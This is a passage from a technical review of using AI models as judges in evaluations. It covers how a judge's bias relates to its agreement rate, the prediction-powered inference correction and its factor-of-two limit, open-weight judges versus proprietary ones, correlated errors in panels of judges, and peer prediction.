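bias = (share of answers that are bad but pass) − (share that are good but fail)

In the example, the bias is 8% − 12%, or −4 points. If all the disagreements went the same way, the bias would be 20 points at the same agreement rate. In general, an agreement rate of r allows a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction.

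A judge's errors can raise one model's score and lower another's, so an agreement rate of r guarantees the models' order only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At the 85% agreement that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, the difference must exceed 30 points. To guarantee the order of two models that are 2 points apart, a judge would need more than 99% agreement on each.

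This is a worst case, and a judge that underrated every model by 4 points would still rank them correctly. But Dorner and colleagues describe a common situation in which the bias grows with the quality of the model. For example, a judge might answer 84 of 100 yes/no questions correctly (the numbers are invented). Models A and B both get those 84 right, but A gets 4 of the remaining questions right and B gets 10.

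The judge marks the extra correct answers wrong because they differ from its own. It also marks the models' remaining wrong answers right because, on a yes/no question, they match its own mistakes. The judge would therefore give its own answers 100, model A 84 + 12 = 96, and model B 84 + 6 = 90, even though model B is the better model.

The researchers reproduced this on MMLU, using GPT-4's answers, which were 84% correct, as the answer key. They graded Claude Sonnet and two fictitious improved versions of it, made by correcting enough of its wrong answers to raise its accuracy by 5 and 10 points. GPT-4's key completely reversed the true order of the three. The effect was weaker with real models. When Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, graded ten leading models, it changed their order substantially but did not fully reverse it.

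Random mistakes do far less harm to a ranking. A simulated judge that made random mistakes on 40% of the questions kept the order almost intact.

High agreement can make a false result more likely. In Arawjo's simulations, ordinary significance tests on raw numerical judge scores most often detected a nonexistent difference when agreement was close to "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge produces little random noise, so a small bias looks like a clear effect. Pass/fail verdicts were safer, but a judge with a κ of 0.81 still gave false positives about 37% of the time in one setting, instead of the intended 5%.

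Bias can also hide a real improvement. Arawjo simulated a student who rewrites an app's instructions so that its feedback is plainer and shorter. The true gain is 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge gives longer feedback higher scores, so the measured difference is −0.08. An agreement check on 15 labelled items per version gives 0.83 out of 1, which most researchers would consider high enough to trust the judge.

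### What the human labels are worth after correction

Once the bias is gone, the judge's value depends on ρ, the correlation between its marks and the human marks on the same model's answers. With unlimited judge verdicts, the tuned estimate makes n human labels as useful as

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. For pass/fail marks,

ρ² = [b / (1 − b)] × (p − m)² / [m(1 − m)]

where b is the model's true score, p is the share of good answers the judge passes, and m is the share of all answers it passes. In the example, ρ² is 4 × 0.09² / (0.76 × 0.24), or about 0.18. The 1,000 human labels are then worth at most about 1,216, which narrows the 95% margin of error from about 2.5 points to 2.2.

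With a limited number of verdicts the gain is smaller. If T is the total number of answers, the formula that Arawjo uses for planning is

effective labels = n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/T)]

For 1,000 human labels among 10,000 answers, this gives the equivalent of about 1,190 human labels. At the 2023 estimates of $0.06 for an AI label and $0.67 for a human one, the judge's 10,000 verdicts would cost $600 and replace 190 human labels worth $127. The judge would save money only if a human label cost more than about $3. Expert labels can easily cost more than that. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

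As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, where the average gain in his simulations was 1.57 times, and advises against using a judge below 0.2. The example judge falls below 0.2 despite its 80% agreement rate.

The formula also shows how little the agreement rate reveals about a judge's usefulness. These three judges grade the same model, with a true score of 0.80:

| Judge | Good answers it passes | Bad answers it fails | Agreement | Bias | Most that 1,000 human labels can be worth |
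|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 100% | 0% | 80% | +20 points | 1,000 |
| The example judge | 85% | 60% | 80% | −4 points | 1,216 |
| Never passes a bad answer | 75% | 100% | 80% | −20 points | 1,600 |

The last judge is badly biased, but its bias is easy to correct and its passes are always reliable, so it is far more useful than the judge whose raw score is nearly right.

### Why the limit is two

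Dorner and colleagues' theorem applies when the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score. In that case, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels.

Intuitively, a strong model makes few mistakes, and a judge that is no more accurate makes at least as many. Suppose the model gets 5% of its answers wrong. In the best case, the judge catches all of these but also wrongly fails good answers that make up another 5% of the total. Half of its fail verdicts are then mistakes, and only people can identify them.

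A short version of the proof starts by replacing each verdict with the best guess it allows. Let R be the share of answers with that verdict that are really good. In the example, R is 680/760, or 0.89, after a pass and 120/240, or 0.50, after a fail. If e is the average of R(1 − R), which is the squared error that remains after guessing, then

ρ² = 1 − e / [b(1 − b)]

The quantity 1 − 2e measures how well these guesses match the human marks. Dorner and colleagues prove that it can't exceed b if the judge's agreement rate doesn't. So e is at least (1 − b)/2, and

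ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b) ≤ 1/2

For a model with a true score of 0.80, the bound is 0.375, which gives the 1,600 in the last row of the table. Only a nearly perfect model comes close to the factor of two.

The researchers also proved that no unbiased method using only the pass/fail marks has a lower variance than tuned PPI, so a different formula can't avoid this limit. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict can help, but the same limit applies to PPI when the judge's probabilities, after calibration, are no more accurate than the model. In the ranking-reversal case, the limit is much tighter, and 1,000 labels are worth at most 1,125.

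### Tests on MMLU and MT-Bench

The theorem gives an upper limit, so Dorner and colleagues also measured ρ² on real data. On MMLU, a judge marked an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and the models they graded ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The gain stayed below two, often far below, except when the strongest judges graded Llama 2 7B.

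When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of verdicts, the gain rose for every model. It stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, and was slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the judge.

On MT-Bench, the researchers compared GPT-4's verdicts with the majority vote of human experts for six chatbots. The gain came close to two for some chatbots but never reached it, because GPT-4 didn't agree with the experts often enough. If a chatbot wins half the time and the judge's mistakes are balanced, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. An agreement rate of 85% then gives a ρ² of 0.49 and a gain of 1.96. This result goes beyond the theorem, because a chatbot in the middle of the table wins only about half its comparisons, well below GPT-4's agreement rate.

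The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, but the MT-Bench result probably still holds, because the 2026 judges that Norman and colleagues tested match the human votes in MT-Bench no better than GPT-4 did. The test also left out ties, which probably makes the judge look more useful than it would be in practice. By the same calculation, the best judges' 96% agreement on JudgeBench would give a gain of about 6.5.

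### Ways round the limit

The factor of two doesn't apply if the judge is better at grading than the model is at answering. This can happen when a task is much easier to check than to do. For example, it is hard to find the factors of a large number but easy to check them by multiplying. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. The limit can also be higher for judges that grade small models, which many companies use to save money.

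Another option is to train a specialised judge, if there are plenty of labels to train it on. Those labels cost money too, so training one makes most sense when it will grade many models on the same task.

Better sampling can also help. Stratified PPI divides the prompts into groups and applies the correction within each group, since a judge that is weak overall may be strong on some subjects. Dorner and colleagues tried this with MMLU's 57 subjects. The gain stayed below two in every subject when GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it exceeded two in only 6 subjects even when Claude judged GPT-4.

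Unell and colleagues' method, Metric Match, selects which answers people should label to estimate how reliable a judge is, not how good a model is. It draws 20 random subsets of the answers and keeps the one on which the judge's agreement with other AI models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. People then label only that subset. Compared with random selection, this reduced the average error by 18.7% and the number of labels needed by 32.5%.

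Metric Match assumes that if a subset reflects how well AI models agree with each other, it also reflects how well the judge agrees with people. If the models share a blind spot, the subset may miss it. The chosen labels also aren't a random sample, so they aren't suitable for reuse in PPI.

Public voting sites could use a judge to decide how often to show users weak or expensive models. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) shows that the judge's predictions can reduce the number of votes on these models without losing precision. It also proves that a site has to keep collecting some human votes, because even a very accurate judge can't reproduce every person's preferences.

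### What stronger assumptions buy

PPI needs new human labels for every model because it makes no assumptions about how the judge errs. Several methods from 2026 need fewer labels, or get more from the same number, by making assumptions about those errors.

**The judge makes the same errors on every model.** Epidemiologists have long used the Rogan–Gladen formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For a judge it becomes

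true score = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good answers the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. The example gives (0.76 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.45 = 0.80, which is correct. If these rates are the same for every model, researchers can measure them once and grade any number of new models without more human labels.

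If the rates differ, the correction can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose a new model also has a true score of 80%, but its mistakes are more convincing and the judge catches only 50% of them. The judge passes 78% of its answers, which is 2 points too low. The formula with the old rates gives 84.4%, which is 4.4 points too high.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Mistral Large judged the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates:

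| | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, Gemma was actually ahead, but the formula put it far behind with apparent certainty. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's good answers from its bad ones, so the formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was only 0.09 for Gemma. It was 0.38 for Qwen. Dividing by such small numbers magnifies any mismatch. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, and its interval just missed the true value.

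Fiedler recommends comparing the judge's error rates across models before using the same rates for all of them. This check requires human labels for every model, so it loses much of the saving in labels. It can also miss problems, since in maths the error rates weren't clearly different but the shared correction still failed.

With separate labels for each model, there is little reason to use the older Rogan–Gladen formula. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that even plain PPI has lower variance in large samples, and that tuned PPI++ reaches the lowest variance theoretically possible for pass/fail marks.

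**The judge's error rates lie within known limits.** If a researcher knew the rates exactly, the factor of two would no longer apply. By a formula in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 human labels and 9,000 judge verdicts would be worth about 2,600 human labels in the example, compared with 1,190 under PPI++. The 2,600 figure would keep rising with more verdicts.

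Nobody knows the judge's error rates exactly, so Shen and colleagues use the human-labelled answers to estimate a plausible range for each. They then find the model score and error rates that best fit all the data, keeping the error rates within those ranges. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, about as much as adding 10% more human labels would. Fitting separate error rates for answers on which the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

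Wide ranges give little benefit, and a range that excludes the true rate adds bias. For fixed rates, the researchers show that this bias remains no matter how much data they collect. Their theory doesn't fully cover the version they tested, which uses the same human labels both to set the ranges and to fit the score.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is harder to certify that a model's failure rate is below a threshold when the judge's error rates aren't known. Suppose the threshold is 25% and the example model, which fails 20% of the time, has 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts. The judge fails 24% of the answers. If the judge's error rates were known, the paper's test would certify the model as long as the judge failed less than about 25.5% of the answers. With error rates estimated from the 100 labels, that cut-off drops to about 19.5%, and the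 model doesn't pass.

That caution keeps the chance of certifying an unsafe model at about 5%, provided the labelled answers are representative. Feng and colleagues' test certifies fewer good models than PPI would, but they accept this because the test explicitly estimates how the judge errs.

**A judge's biases can be detected from the text of the answers it compares.** *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) tries to improve the judge itself. Its method, CallM, learns from human-labelled comparisons where the judge is over- or underconfident, for example when one answer is longer or comes from the judge's own model family. It then adjusts the judge's confidence to match the human preference rate in many such groups at once. CallM doesn't need a list of these groups because it works from a numerical representation of the two answers.

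Across five datasets, CallM typically reduced the error linked to position by 64%, to length by 60% and to model family by 46%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. Specifying which groups CallM should check reduced the errors further, so researchers can benefit from naming biases they already know about.

The method needs many labels, and the gains were largest on the biggest datasets, which had tens of thousands of comparisons. On MT-Bench, which had only 709 comparisons, accuracy rose by about one percentage point. The method can also miss a bias that the numerical representation doesn't capture, is less reliable for rare groups, and reproduces any flaws in the human labels.

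**The researcher has tested for the biases that matter.** *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) describes a method that needs no human labels. It changes features that shouldn't affect the score, such as formatting, and measures how much the judge's scores move. It then pulls the scores towards the middle and adds random noise, so that such changes rarely move them by more than a set amount. On Arena-Hard, the adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

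The guarantee covers only the answers in that test, and only changes whose effects are no larger than those measured. Pulling the scores together also shrinks the real differences between models. Feuer and colleagues point out that they try to recover the judgement the judge would have made without the bias, which may still be wrong. A judge that always accepts the same false claim, however the answer is formatted, would pass this test easily.

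## Can open judges or panels replace a single proprietary judge?

An open-weight judge can replace a proprietary one in many chatbot comparisons, but the best proprietary judges make far fewer mistakes on hard questions that have a correct answer. Using a panel of judges instead of one helps less than might be expected because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In one careful test, nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

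Open judges and panels both reduce the risk from a judge's retirement, since nobody can withdraw a model that researchers have downloaded, and a panel can still be used after losing a member. But a judge outside a company's control can still make the same errors as that company's model.

### Open judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts

The first open judges were small models that researchers trained specifically to judge. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) describe the usual method in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. Researchers collect instructions and several models' answers, get a verdict on each answer or pair of answers, and fine-tune an open-weight model to produce the same verdicts, sometimes with explanations.

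Open judges were often trained on verdicts from OpenAI's models. JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's grades for pairs of answers, and PandaLM on GPT-3.5's choices. Prometheus grades one answer at a time against a stated criterion, and GPT-4 wrote the instructions and answers in its training data as well as the grades. Openness therefore didn't make these judges independent of OpenAI's models, whose stylistic preferences they could inherit.

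The judges did well on their own test sets. Prometheus's marks had a correlation of 0.86 with the key, compared with 0.74 for the November 2023 version of GPT-4. But that key also came from GPT-4, so the result mainly shows that Prometheus had learned to imitate its teacher. Huang and colleagues then tried four of these judges on other tests:

| Judge | Source of training verdicts | MT-Bench | LLMBar, natural pairs | LLMBar, "Neighbor" pairs |
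|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | GPT-4 | 48.7% | 62.0% | 23.1% |
| PandaLM 7B | GPT-3.5 | 55.2% | 59.0% | 16.5% |
| Auto-J 13B | People | 51.7% | 70.0% | 20.9% |
| Prometheus (13B on MT-Bench, 7B on LLMBar) | GPT-4 | 53.2% | 53.0% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | – | 66.9% | 93.5% | 64.2% |

Random guessing scores 50% on LLMBar, but all four judges scored far below that on the "Neighbor" pairs, where the wrong answer looks more polished. Auto-J had the same problem despite its human labels, so copying GPT-4 can't be the whole explanation.

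Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turned the judges into classifiers for one kind of task. They trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model that can't write text, on JudgeLM's data, and it scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test set, compared with 82.4% for JudgeLM. The judges had also largely stopped following instructions. Auto-J and Prometheus did about equally well whether or not the prompt told them to assess a specific quality such as factual accuracy. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual output format even when the researchers asked them to reason first.

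As a remedy, the researchers sent GPT-4 the cases in which the open judge had low confidence. This matched GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost, but it made the evaluation depend on GPT-4 again.

### General open-weight models as judges

A simpler approach is to give the grading instructions to a general open-weight chatbot. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, did this with Llama 3.1 70B, which had come close to GPT-4o on JUDGE-BENCH. Its ranking of chatbots on Arena-Hard's prompts had a 0.93 correlation with Chatbot Arena's, about as high as AlpacaEval 2 achieved with GPT-4 as judge. Whichever judge the researchers used, agreement with human votes fell sharply for models of similar quality, so much of the 0.93 correlation comes from ranking models that clearly differ in quality.

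The judges that Norman and colleagues tested included several newer open-weight models. The table compares their κ with that of three proprietary judges:

| Judge | Weights | MT-Bench | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.72 | $0.60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.69 | $0.15 |
| GLM-5 | Open | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.60 | $1.00 |
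| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.55 | $0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | Proprietary | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.61 | $2.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.84 | $2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Proprietary | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | $5.00 |

Open and proprietary judges perform similarly on MT-Bench and RewardBench. On JudgeBench, the best proprietary judge is clearly ahead of the best open one. Excluding ties, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer in about 4% of pairs and Kimi K2.5 in about 14%. But Kimi and gpt-oss-120b both beat GPT-5.4, so a proprietary judge isn't always more accurate. Kimi also had almost no position bias, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both had a good deal of it.

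Results are similar for open-ended answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, covering relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They scored twelve judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts (A, B and tie), so a judge can't score well by calling everything a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 49.4, followed by GPT-5 with 46.8 and the open-weight Qwen3-32B with 46.5. On overall quality alone, Qwen3-32B came first.

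None of these scores is impressive. A baseline that always gives the most common verdict matched people on 66% of judgements, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only single judge to beat it, at 69%.

An open judge can outperform proprietary ones on specialised tasks. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), six judges checked translations of English requirements into formal logic. An open-weight Llama model came closest to the experts' verdicts, and the newest proprietary models did worst because they were too strict. GPT-5.4 gave its own translations an average score of 0.634, while Llama gave the same translations 0.856.

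Training an open judge for a single task can also work well. *OSReward* (2026) compares judges that grade AI agents operating a computer. The best general open-weight judges did almost as well as the best proprietary ones, and OS-Shepherd-9B, a small model trained for the task, matched the average proprietary judge. This fits Huang and colleagues' results, because their specialised judges failed mainly when they had to grade something unfamiliar.

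### The case for a panel

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing one large judge with several small ones from different companies. The researchers, who worked at Cohere, used a panel of Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For factual questions, each judge decided whether an answer contained the reference answer, and the panel took the majority verdict. For Arena-Hard, the panel averaged the judges' scores.

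| | Natural Questions (κ) | TriviaQA (κ) | HotpotQA (κ) | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| Best single panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.917 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on every test and cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo. It was also more even-handed, as the gap between its scores and human scores varied less from model to model. On one set of questions, the standard deviation of that gap was 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. If a judge favours its own answers, its bias counts for less because it has only one of three votes.

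GPT-4 was a weak baseline here, though. All three panel members beat it on Natural Questions, and an instruction not to "overthink" raised GPT-4's κ there from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel did little better than its own best member on the factual questions and slightly worse on HotpotQA. Only Command R has open weights, so this panel spread the dependence on model providers over three companies without removing it.

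### Nine judges and two effective votes

The argument for larger panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a jury grows, if each juror is right more often than not and the jurors' errors are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether AI judges' errors are independent.

Kohli's panel had nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Most of the tests used natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and he took their most common answer as correct.

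For each pair of judges, he calculated φ, the correlation between their mistakes. It is 0 if the judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same items. He used the average φ over all pairs to calculate the number of effective votes.

The formula follows from how averaging reduces noise. If k judges each have variance v and every pair has correlation φ, the variance of their average is

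v × [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k

The average of n independent judges has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the MNLI dataset, φ averaged 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes

As more similar judges join the panel, the formula approaches a limit of 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes. The first five judges already supply about 2.0.

The panel did little to improve on its best member:

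| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The judges were unanimous on 319 items but wrong on 9% of them, so unanimity is much weaker evidence of a correct label than it seems.

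More complex ways of combining the judges' votes helped very little. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates solely from how the judges agree with one another, lowered it to 70.7%. Across the four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method, which chose weights to cancel correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

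Using only the best judge from each family did not help either, as the seven remaining judges amounted to 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

### How far the result reaches

Nine votes is too high a standard for this panel, because some items are contested and everyone tends to get those "wrong" together. Kohli applied the same formula to ten human labels per item, drawn independently from people's answers, and they were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. But contested items don't explain most of the shortfall. When he shuffled each judge's mistakes among items with similar levels of human disagreement, φ dropped to 0.06, or about six effective votes for nine judges.

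The narrow range of tasks is a more serious limitation. Three of the four datasets test language inference, and only the fourth, RewardBench, compares chatbot answers. In all four, judges choose from two or three fixed options. They might disagree in more useful ways about long answers, which have more qualities to weigh.

The evidence so far doesn't suggest that panels outperform a single proprietary judge. On the open-ended answers in PRIMEAPE, a majority vote of the five best judges scored 48.9, just below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 49.4, and a vote of all twelve scored 45.7. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), whose tasks include rating the notes that programmers attach to code changes, also reports no consistent gain from multi-agent judging.

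Kohli's result is compatible with Verga and colleagues' because the two studies mostly compare panels with different baselines. Verga and colleagues tested whether a cheap panel could replace GPT-4, which was a poor judge on their tasks. Kohli mainly compares his panel with the best of nine judges. On MNLI, his panel's accuracy was more than four points higher than that of its average member, which scored about 67.5%.

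Kohli describes the earlier study by Verga and colleagues as comparing a panel with the average judge. This is slightly imprecise, because the study reports every member's score, and the panel narrowly beat its best member on most tests. Its judges were smaller, older models, which may make less similar mistakes.

A researcher needs human labels to find out which judge is best. Someone who has these labels should probably use the best judge alone. Without them, a panel is a reasonable protection against choosing a bad judge.

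### Thirty-two judges

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the test with 32 judges on the same three inference tasks. The panel was still worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes by the measure based on right and wrong answers.

This measure ignores how the human labels were divided. If 60% of people chose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, a judge who picks the second label counts as just as wrong as one who picks the third. The researchers therefore also compared the panel's vote shares with the human ones:

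equivalent number of people = (expected squared error of one random person's label) / (squared error of the panel's vote shares)

On MNLI, this is about 0.454 / 0.197, or 2.3 people. It is 3.8 and 3.4 on the other two inference tasks, and only 1.5 on a separate set of possibly toxic comments. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges would raise the MNLI figure to only 2.4.

Choosing panel members carefully helps a little. The researchers started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with models that made different mistakes. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, yet the panels became 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The researchers compared thousands of panels on the same items they used to score them, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

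### Why different companies' models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options.

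Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, but only by 2.2 percentage points after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect, with an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raising agreement by about 5.5 points. In *OSReward*, judges from the same family also agreed only slightly more than judges from different families (κ of 0.73 versus 0.71).

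Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so a third is too low a baseline. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used other models' wrong answers to estimate how tempting each option was. Among 18 models from six families, they still found pairs from different companies that shared more errors than these estimates would predict, including pairs among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

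Shared errors distort grading when the judge relies on its own knowledge. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and treated its answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The same mechanism reversed the ranking in Dorner and colleagues' experiment.

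*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested how judges rate the correctness of written answers without seeing an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B).

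The researchers adapted Cohen's κ to separate similarity from accuracy. In their version, observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to the options. Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

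Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models with models of similar ability from other developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The cause is still unclear. The models date from early 2025 or before, but if the trend has continued, a panel of today's best models may have even fewer effective votes than Kohli's did.

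Adjusting the votes for shared errors has improved accuracy little so far. Kuai and colleagues combined GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B as judges. A majority vote was 84.7% accurate, weighting each judge's vote by its accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and adding a penalty for shared errors raised it to 88.2%. Accuracy weights helped much more here than in Kohli's panel, probably because these three judges differ more in ability.

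### Letting models examine each other

Some researchers try to replace the trusted judge with a group of models that evaluate one another. In *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), the same pool of models writes the questions, answers them and grades the answers. A user describes a task, such as summarizing clinical notes, and the system ranks the models without human labels. Because the questions are new, no model can have memorized them.

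The simplest version averages the judges' marks. Another version weights them:

model's score = sum over questions of [question weight × sum over judges of (judge weight × mark)]

A question gets more weight if the models' marks on it vary widely, since a question that all the models answer equally well can't separate them. A judge gets more weight if it tends to agree with the rest of the panel, so a judge that gave random or constant marks ended up with zero weight.

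With weights, the method's ranking of thirteen models had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the correct ranking. But an experiment on science questions with known answers was easy because GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were judging weaker models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama), so it doesn't show that models can rank others as strong as themselves.

The weights are also based on the assumption that agreement is a sign of reliability. In an invented example, two judges reward long answers and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, while a third scores the content and has a correlation of 0.3 with each of them. If each judge's weight is proportional to its average correlation with the other two, the biased judges get 39% each and the judge that scores content gets 21%, less than the 33% it would get in a plain average.

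Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-PRE*, select judges with an entrance exam instead. A candidate has to do the following:

- Give the same verdict when the two answers change places.
- Prefer a plain answer to the question over a well-written answer to a slightly different question.
- Be more confident about easy comparisons than about hard ones.

The judges that pass then grade the answers together. In pairwise comparisons, the panel matched human preferences 74.6% of the time on summaries (GPT-4 alone: 73.7%), 78.2% on general questions (78.2%) and 81.6% on dialogue (80.9%), a gain of at most 0.9 points. The gain was 3 to 6 points when judges marked each answer separately on a five-level scale.

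The exam doesn't use human labels, but it still requires trusting a model. The researchers made easy comparisons by pairing GPT-4 with a much weaker model, which assumes they already knew which was better. GPT-4 could also write the altered questions. A judge could pass all three parts and still accept invented citations, because the exam doesn't test for them.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction comes from economics, where researchers developed it to reward honest reports that nobody can check. It scores a judge by how well its verdicts predict another judge's verdicts on the same answers. Plain agreement would be a poor score, since two judges who pass everything always agree. A simple version therefore subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway:

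score = (agreement on the same answers) − (agreement between verdicts on different answers)

Suppose the other judge passes 60% of answers. These invented cases show what the score rewards:

| Judge being scored | Agreement on the same answers | Agreement on different answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Passes 60%, and both judges assess quality with independent mistakes | 75% | 52% | 0.23 |
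| Passes 60%, and both judges pass the longer answers | 95% | 52% | 0.43 |

The score is correctly zero for the judge that passes everything. If the judges' mistakes are independent, only answer quality connects their verdicts, so a judge can raise its score only by assessing quality better. But a shared preference for length also connects their verdicts, and in this example following that preference scores nearly twice as high as assessing quality honestly.

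Kohli tested the assumption of independent mistakes and found it false for current models. The Dawid–Skene method also relies on this assumption, which may be why the method made his panel less accurate on MNLI. Peer prediction can identify a lazy or random judge without human labels, but finding an error that all the judges share requires outside evidence, such as a human verdict or an answer that a program can check.

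## Can public votes supply an independent measure?

Public votes don't depend on AI judges, so they are a good check on them. Each vote comes from a person who doesn't know which models wrote the answers. But a vote only records which answer that person liked, and that can depend on style as much as content. Votes also aren't fully independent of AI companies, which are paying customers of the largest voting site.

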